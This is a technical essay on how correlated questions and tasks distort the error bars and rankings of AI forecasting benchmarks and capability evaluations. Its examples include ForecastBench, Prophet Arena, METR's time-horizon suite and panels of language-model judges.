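Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected to the comparison between models and superforecasters in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, working largely alone, whereas in practice they discuss questions and update their answers. Some of the market questions could be answered from sports or climate records. The models may also be copying market prices, since the institute had earlier found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In April, the company had already complained in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the comparison is extrapolated instead of head-to-head, because the models and the humans answered entirely different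 questions.

That last objection is the most serious one when questions are correlated. If two forecasters answer the same questions, an unexpected event affects both scores, and its effect partly cancels when they are compared. Here different events affect each side's score, so their effects don't cancel in this way. The superforecasters' market score comes from 57 resolved questions, all forecast on 21 July 2024, the day Joe Biden left the presidential race. Any questions about American politics in the set therefore depended on the same event.

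Dominus calculates that the superforecasters beat the market price on those questions by 0.0173, with an interval of 0.0016 to 0.0354. His bootstrap resamples single questions, which treats them as independent. An average correlation of only 0.004 between the questions would produce a design effect of 1.2, enough to bring zero into the interval. The human benchmark in the parity claim is therefore itself uncertain, even though the published index shows it to one decimal place.

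The July announcement doesn't state what its bootstrap resampled. If it resampled single questions, its intervals are probably too narrow. "Statistically indistinguishable" means that a test failed to find a difference, and a test that allowed for correlation would fail more often. With a design effect of 2, the p-value of 0.14 would become 0.22. But the wider intervals would also make parity harder to show, because an evaluator would have to rule out differences large enough to matter.

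Dominus also tested whether any entry does better than the market. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 of the 527 entries scored significantly worse than the market price and none scored significantly better. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters scored significantly better. The 442 results aren't independent, because the entries answered overlapping questions and many stayed close to the same market prices. Half of the market questions had a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1, so most of the evidence comes from the other half.

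The difficulty adjustment assumes that when a question is harder for the market, it is harder for everyone by the same amount. Dominus found that the average forecaster's score worsens by only about two thirds as much as the market's. This flaw could have affected these comparisons, but when he corrected for the superforecasters' mix of questions, their lead over the market hardly changed.

The Forecasting Research Institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, along with new dataset questions. In mid-November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), still cited the July result as evidence that AI now equals or beats the best humans on ordinary questions. The first open problem it lists is whether AI can make conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Such questions would test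 whether AI understands how events depend on each other, which none of these leaderboards currently measures.

A new round would remove the extrapolation if humans and models answered the same questions on the same day, but it would still be one batch. Several smaller rounds spread over a year would give more information about the human benchmark than one large round.

### Resampling in Prophet Arena

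Prophet Arena has language models forecast events that people bet on in prediction markets. One event can have several markets, such as one for each candidate in an election. According to *bootstrap*, AI Prophet's documentation for the benchmark's confidence intervals, the code resamples individual markets by default. It resamples whole events only if the input already contains one averaged score per event.

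Resampling by market captures how much scores vary but ignores how they vary together, although the documentation says it captures the variance both within and across events. In an election with two candidates, a forecaster who gives them 70% and 30% gets the same Brier score on both markets. Resampling by market counts those two scores as separate pieces of evidence, so the interval it produces should be 41% wider.

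Resampling by market can also overstate uncertainty. If five candidates each have a 20% chance of winning and the forecaster says so, the winner's market always scores 0.64 and the other four each score 0.04. The average for the event is 0.16 whoever wins, but resampling by market would still show variation in it. Resampling by event gives the right answer in both cases, so it would be a better default.

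The code also resamples each forecaster separately. This is fine for estimating the uncertainty in one forecaster's score but misleading for comparing forecasters. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between models. If two models' scores have that correlation and are equally variable, treating their intervals as independent makes the margin of error for the difference 1.6 times as large as it should be. A reader who checks whether the intervals overlap could miss a real difference between the models, even though each interval may be too narrow on its own. Drawing the same events for every model in each resample would account for the correlation between models.

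### Tournaments about AI progress

In most tournaments, the outcomes of some questions share a cause. In a tournament about AI progress, the pace of progress can affect nearly every outcome. If models improve faster than people expected, they will pass the thresholds on one benchmark after another, and forecasters who expected slow progress will be wrong each time.

The best-known example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute later scored them on 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall.

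Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a summary of the institute's work, reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the advances that occurred, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

For a single outcome, those averages favour the experts by about 2.5 to 1. For four independent outcomes, the ratio would be about 41 to 1, which would be strong evidence. But suppose the outcomes all depended on whether progress was fast, and each group's probabilities mainly reflected how likely it thought fast progress was. The four outcomes together would then favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1, because they would all provide the same information. The actual ratio is between these two figures, probably nearer the lower one.

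The comparison also covers only advances that happened, so someone who gave every advance a high probability would score very well. Interpreting the result therefore requires scores on the advances that didn't happen.

Forecasters who thought rapid AI progress very unlikely in 2022 were wrong about the next three years, so anyone who relied on their views about AI should give those views less weight. The results don't show that AI experts forecast AI better in general, because an expert who always expects fast progress would have done well in this period regardless of how well they reasoned. The overall tie also doesn't rule out a real difference in either direction, because the 38 questions covered only a handful of topics. If the questions fell evenly into four topics with a correlation of 0.3 inside each, they would carry about as much information as 11 independent questions.

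Organisers could learn more by asking relative questions, such as which of two benchmarks models will master first. A general acceleration affects both benchmarks, so the answer depends less on the overall pace. Subtracting the national error helps in judging election forecasts for the same reason. Organisers could also repeat the tournament every year to see whether the same people are right both when progress speeds up and when it slows down.

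### Generating more varied questions

An organiser can try to write less correlated questions instead of adjusting for correlation afterwards. This used to be too expensive because people had to write and resolve the questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used language models to do both. They criticise earlier automated benchmarks for relying on recurring data, which makes questions correlated or trivial. Independent outcomes are among their main aims, partly so that luck doesn't help forecasters too much.

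Bosse and colleagues' system starts from 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, so that the questions cover current events. Language models with web access drafted 14,073 questions from these texts, and other models checked each one for quality, ambiguity and ease of resolution. A final step grouped questions with similar wording and removed duplicates, leaving 1,499 questions about events between mid-October and the end of December 2025. The researchers estimate that about 4% of the questions were too flawed to resolve, compared with about 8% on Metaculus.

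As a test of variety, GPT-5.2 rated the similarity of random pairs of questions within each of 12 topics. It rated 70% of the pairs as completely different and found no duplicates. This shows that the questions cover different things, but their outcomes may still depend on each other. The set has 84 questions on hurricanes and extreme weather and 121 on diplomacy over the war in Gaza. The collapse of a ceasefire could decide many of the Gaza questions, including those about aid deliveries, hostage releases and troop withdrawals.

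Some questions on different topics are also related. A US government shutdown began on 1 October 2025, just as Bosse and colleagues were finishing the questions, and kept one from resolving because the official data never appeared. A shutdown can also delay regulators' decisions and economic statistics, which Bosse and colleagues classify under different topics.

Score differences between models can be correlated even when the outcomes are independent. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution announces a plan, questions about whether it will act within three months almost always resolve "no". A model that forecasts accordingly gains on all such questions, whether they concern European regulations or Canadian labour agreements. All the models they tested also gave "yes" too high a probability, with average forecasts between 0.37 and 0.42, when only 29% of questions resolved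 that way. Being a little more sceptical may be a real skill, but this one skill can improve a model's score on hundreds of questions.

The 12 topics differ in size, and the average question shares its topic with about 180 others. If score differences within a topic have a correlation of just 0.01, the design effect is 2.8, and the 1,499 questions carry as much information as about 540 independent ones. Bosse and colleagues resampled the questions and report that GPT-5 beat the smaller GPT-5 Mini in 99.1% of bootstrap samples. A design effect of 2.8 would lower that figure to about 92%.

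The gap between the best model, Gemini 3 Pro (0.134), and GPT-5 (0.149) was larger and is more likely to hold up. In a separate experiment, having models forecast several subquestions first improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132 on 500 questions. That gain calls for more caution because it appeared in only 94.4% of samples. The researchers also gathered the evidence for the subquestions two days later, which may have helped on many questions at once.

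The main advantage of generating questions automatically is that an organiser can easily do it often. Suppose all questions in one period share a shock that gives every pair of score differences a correlation of 0.01. Then 1,500 questions asked in a single autumn provide as much information as about 94 independent ones. If the same 1,500 were spread over twelve months, with 125 questions a month and a separate shock each month, they would be equivalent to about 670. Some causes last longer than a month, so the real gain would be smaller, but spreading the questions out requires almost nothing except a longer wait.

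## Capability tests built from related tasks

Several tasks in a capability test may use the same text, need the same skill or depend on the same scoring program, so an AI system that fails one is more likely to fail the others. These shared causes are part of the test itself, whereas forecasting questions share causes in the outside world, such as elections and storms.

### Why task results move together

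Reading tests usually ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Some coding tests set several tasks in one codebase, with the same effect. Tasks that share no material can still be related if they all need the same skill, such as finding security holes.

The testing software can cause correlated results on tasks that have nothing else in common. If the tool that lets a model run commands cuts off long outputs, every task with long outputs becomes harder. A grading program that rejects an unusual answer format will mark correct answers in that format wrong on any subject.

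A leak of test items into the training data is harder to notice. If the questions and answers were online when a developer collected training data, the model may score higher on all of them without being more capable. The spread of the scores doesn't reveal a leak, or any other shock common to every item, so an evaluator needs private tasks for comparison.

### Error bars on language model tests

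Miller used Anthropic models on three tests to compare ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for correlation within groups of questions. The last column below is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio of the clustered standard error to the ordinary one.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
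| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |

MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Its figures imply a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. At that correlation, translating the problems into more languages could not raise the effective number of questions above about 890.

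Miller concluded that the Llama 3 technical report probably gave margins of error that were too narrow for reading tests. Its margins for tests with partial credit tended to be too wide because it used a formula meant for pass-or-fail scores.

He also recommends comparing two models question by question, which makes the comparison more precise because models tend to find the same questions hard.

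In 2025 Sam Bowyer, Laurence Aitchison and Desi Ivanova warned against using standard error formulas on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. For example, if a model passes all 30 tasks in a test, the ordinary standard error is zero. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely gives a 95% interval from 89% to 99.9%.

Bayesian models can also handle related tasks by giving each group of tasks its own success rate, drawn from a distribution that all the groups share. Suppose the overall success rate is 60% and results within a group have a correlation of 0.25. A system that passes all three tasks in one group gets an estimated success rate of 80% for that group, because three results are too few to justify 100%. HiBayES, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, applies the same idea at several levels, such as attempts within tasks and tasks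 within subject areas. With only a few groups, the results depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions about how much the groups differ.

The tools for putting error bars on AI tests already exist, but *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* describes their adoption as uneven.

### Rankings that depend on the grouping

Related tasks can also affect which model ranks first. Suppose a test has 60 questions on algebra, 20 on geometry and 20 on logic. One model gets 90% of the algebra questions right and 50% of the rest. Another gets 70% of the algebra questions right and 75% of the rest. If each question counts equally, the first model leads by 74% to 72%. If each subject counts equally, the second leads by 73% to 63%.

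In 2024 Charlotte Siska and colleagues found that accounting for correlations between prompts could change the ranking of models on major benchmarks. The correlations came partly from prompts with similar meanings and partly from weaknesses that many models shared. No one seems to have published a repeat of the study on current models, which fail so few questions on many older benchmarks that the same correlations may no longer matter.

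### Repeated attempts and new tasks

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so evaluators often run each task several times. This removes some of the luck in single attempts but none of the luck in which tasks the test happens to contain. With n tasks and K attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

(1/n) × [variance between tasks + (average variance within a task)/K].

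Miller works through a case in which tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one attempt per task, two attempts reduce the variance by a third, four by a half and six by five ninths, and the reduction can never exceed two thirds. The results of two attempts at the same task have a correlation of 1/3 in this case, so repeating one task, however many times, never gives a more precise estimate than attempting three different tasks once each.

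The correlation can be much higher in practice. METR, a research non-profit, measures AI agents on software tasks and runs each task about six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success on each mixed task was 50%, the correlation between attempts at the same task is 2/3. Six attempts at a task then provide only as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

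In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found the same pattern in METR's data on 26 AI systems. In 83% of cases, a system's attempts at one task either all succeeded or all failed. If attempts were independent and their chance of success depended only on task length, this would happen about 60% of the time.

Miller advises against trying to avoid the problem by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. At a temperature of zero, a model may always answer correctly a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always miss one it used to get right 40% of the time. This removes the randomness within tasks but increases the differences between them. In his example with evenly spread success rates, the variance between tasks triples.

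### Testlets

Educational testers dealt with this problem long before language models existed. Their standard approach, item response theory, estimates a person's ability and each question's difficulty together. In the simplest version, the log-odds of a correct answer are

ability − difficulty.

This model assumes that a person's answers are independent once ability and difficulty are known. Several questions on one passage violate the assumption, because someone who knows the subject of the passage has an advantage on all of them. Testers call such a group a testlet. In 1999 Eric Bradlow, Howard Wainer and Xiaohui Wang published a model with an extra term for each combination of person and testlet. In its simplest form, the log-odds become

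ability − difficulty + the person's advantage on this testlet.

The advantage averages zero across people, and a larger spread means that answers within the testlet are more strongly correlated. Suppose someone would otherwise have a 50% chance of answering each of four questions in a testlet correctly, and the advantage is equally likely to be +1 or −1. That chance becomes either 73% or 27%. The average is still 50%, but the chance of getting all four right rises from 6% to about 15%. A tester who ignores the advantage will overestimate how precisely the test measures ability.

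The same model suits AI tests, with systems in place of people and task families in place of passages. When comparing two systems, the extra term matters more than the family's difficulty, which mostly cancels out.

### METR's time horizon

METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. The suite METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, ranging from about a second to 30 hours, in roughly 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks each.

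In a March 2026 research note, METR describes the statistical model. A system's chance of completing a task of length t is

1 / [1 + (t/h)^β],

where h is the time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR finds the values of h and β that best fit each system's results.

To keep large families from dominating, each task in a family of m gets a weight of 1/√m, so the family's total weight is √m. This total equals the family's effective sample size if every pair of its tasks has a correlation of 1/(1 + √m).

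| Tasks in family | Weight of each | Total weight | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 4.5 | 0.18 |

The implied correlation between tasks falls as the family grows, as it does with Metaculus's weights on related questions, though there is no obvious reason why tasks in larger families should be less alike. Under this rule, the whole suite counts as at most 134 independent tasks. Dropping the weights has little effect, changing the time horizons by less than 10%.

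The weights affect the estimate itself. For the margin of error, METR uses a bootstrap with three levels:

1. Draw families at random, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the suite.
2. Within each of these families, draw tasks in the same way.
3. For each of these tasks, draw attempts in the same way.
4. Recompute the weights, fit the curve and record the time horizon.

After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval. The first step alone is an ordinary cluster bootstrap. The second and third steps are arguably unnecessary, because a family's results already include the chance variation from its tasks and attempts, and redrawing them adds that variation again. For a simple average over families of four tasks with a correlation of 1/3 and one attempt each, redrawing the tasks would make the interval about 12% too wide.

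METR runs the bootstrap separately for each system. As in Prophet Arena, comparing two systems would require drawing the same families for both.

### How wide the intervals are

METR (2026) reports that expanding its suite from 170 to 228 tasks made its estimates more precise. The larger suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

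The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already too capable for the larger suite to measure precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives it a time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is so high because the suite has few tasks longer than 12 hours and none longer than 30, which leaves little evidence of where the model's success rate would drop. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

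METR's March note also examines how much the results depend on choices in the analysis. These are the main effects on the 50% horizon:

| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Correct a mistake that made the fitted curves too shallow | Recent models down by up to 20% |
| Use other reasonable curves | Recent models down by up to 35% |
| Count only private tasks | Opus 4.6 down by 40%, most others changed by 5–10% or less |
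| Allow for errors in the human times | Opus 4.6 down by roughly 25–40%, very uncertain |
| Treat all tasks over 8 hours as 8 hours | Recent models down by 10–15% |
| Drop the family weights | Less than 10% |

Most of the alternatives give results within the published intervals, and METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis.

Results on short tasks can have a large effect on the estimate of a long time horizon. The fitted curve implies that a strong model should almost never fail a very short task. Occasional failures make the best-fitting curve shallower, so it crosses 50% success at a longer task length. When METR counted every Opus 4.6 attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

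The same type of curve is fitted to every bootstrap sample, so the interval doesn't account for the risk that the curve has the wrong shape. Nguyen and Fithian tested more flexible curves by fitting them to some task families and predicting results on the others. Leaving out single tasks would have been a weaker test, because other tasks from the same family would have remained in the fitting data.

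Their curves predicted success better than METR-style curves on all 12 measures they used. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems, so an increase in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller step than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. For systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

### Links that the families miss

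The private-task result for Opus 4.6 came almost entirely from the suite's five RE-Bench tasks, which are public and concern AI research. Opus 4.5 had success rates of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% on four of them, and Opus 4.6 had success rates of 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% on the same four.

Either a leak or a new skill could produce such a jump. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR noted that all the RE-Bench tasks involve optimisation, which Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good at. The task names suggest that each RE-Bench task counts as its own family. If so, neither the weights nor the bootstrap accounts for the skill the tasks share.

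*How to game the METR plot* describes a similar problem in the earlier suite. Only six samples took people between two and four hours, and most were cybersecurity contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0% on them, which according to the post may reflect Anthropic's caution about cybersecurity skills. If so, the model failed because of the tasks' subject, but its failure appears on the curve as an effect of their length.

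Nguyen and Fithian replace METR's weights with a term for the difficulty of each task family. This term is the same for every AI system, so it can't represent one system's special strength in a family, as a testlet term would. A testlet term would be a natural addition, but it would be hard to estimate precisely with about 80 families, many of them small.

Some errors shared across tasks have little effect on comparisons over time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time, which is how long the horizon takes to double as new models appear, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all tasks take twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the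 rate of growth stays the same. An error that affected only the longest tasks would change the trend, because only recent models can do them.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Adding longer tasks would address the suite's shortage of hard tasks, but the gain in precision would depend on how many different skills the new tasks required, as well as how many tasks were added.

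### Judges that make the same mistakes

When no program can check an answer, evaluators often use another language model to grade it. Using a single judge for the whole test can make scoring errors correlated across items, so some evaluators take a majority vote from a panel of judges.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers as judges on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each judge decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above about 2.6.

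The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member 71.8%. Kohli estimated that a panel of judges with the same individual error rates but independent mistakes would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Giving more accurate judges more weight, or using other standard methods of combining votes, closed at most 11% of the gap.

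Some of the correlation comes from the questions. A third of them were ones people disagreed on most, so the judges may sometimes have shared a reasonable minority view. Kohli allowed for this by grouping questions by how much people disagreed, but this explained only 7% of the gap, or 14% with finer groups. Human annotators aren't fully independent either, and Kohli puts their effective number at 5.8 on the same questions.

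Adding more judges has hardly helped. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on the same kinds of questions and still found only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. When they instead measured how well the panel reproduced the way human opinion divides among the possible answers, it was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 people.

Choosing judges that make different mistakes may help more. In panels of five or seven, Li, Yu and Li replaced at most two of the most accurate judges with less accurate ones whose mistakes were different. The panels became more diverse and their accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, a small gain for tests of about 1,000 items.

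Adding tasks doesn't correct an error that all the judges share. Suppose two models are equally good, but every judge prefers longer answers, so the wordier model wins 55% of comparisons. With 400 comparisons, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, and the result could be chance. With 10,000, it falls to 0.5 points, and the wordier model appears clearly better.

An evaluator can measure this kind of bias by having people grade a random sample of the answers and comparing their grades with the judges'. However, Kohli cites a proof that if the judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human grades needed by more than half.

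### Overlapping benchmarks

Developers usually report results on many benchmarks, some of which contain the same tasks. The suite METR uses to measure time horizons includes 157 tasks from a collection called HCAST and five from RE-Bench, so a model's time horizon and its RE-Bench score partly measure performance on the same tasks. Leading on both is therefore somewhat less impressive than leading on two benchmarks with no tasks in common.

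Benchmarks with no tasks in common can still measure the same ability. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three underlying factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that one component explained nearly 80% of the variation between models on standard benchmarks, and three components explained about 97%.

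The participation ratio, which Li, Yu and Li use to measure diversity among judges, converts the components' shares of variation into an effective number of dimensions. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. If one component accounts for 80% of the variation, the ratio can't exceed 1/0.8², or about 1.6, however many benchmarks there are.

Comparing the best current models may still take more than one or two benchmarks. Studies of this kind include both weak and strong models, and strong models do better at almost everything, so their scores on different benchmarks are correlated. Similarly, children's shoe sizes and reading scores are closely related across a whole primary school but hardly related within one class. Among models of similar overall ability, particular strengths, such as Opus 4.6's skill at optimisation, account for more of the differences.

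The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number using item response theory, and METR's curves give each system one main measure of ability. Nguyen and Fithian also assume a single dimension of ability and don't test whether one is enough. A single number is useful for tracking progress over several years, but it can't show that two systems with the same score are good at different things.

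### Failing everything at once

Two systems can have the same success rate on every task and still differ in how often they fail several tasks together. Suppose an AI agent gets batches of five related tasks and succeeds on 80% of tasks overall. This table shows how often it fails all five tasks in a batch. The middle row assumes that each batch has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution.

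| Relationship between failures | Average success | Chance of failing all five |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 0.03% |
| Correlation of 0.25 | 80% | 1.6% |
| One skill decides the whole batch | 80% | 20% |

Someone who needs at least one of the five tasks done should care much more about the last column than about the average. A clustered standard error doesn't provide this information, because it describes the uncertainty in the average.

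The same difference determines whether retrying helps. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on every attempt and the attempts are independent, six attempts at a task will all fail only 1.6% of the time. GPT-5's success rate was near 50% on METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, but it failed every attempt on about a third of them. Running it again would rarely have helped on those tasks.

Safety checks that use several models have the same weakness. In Kohli's main experiment, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. Each judge's error rate was between 28% and 36%, so if their errors were independent, all nine would be wrong on about one question in 25,000.

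Evaluators could report the share of task families in which a system fails every task, alongside its average score. They would need many families to measure that share precisely. If a system failed every task in 4 of 80 families, the 95% interval for the true share would be about 2% to 12%.
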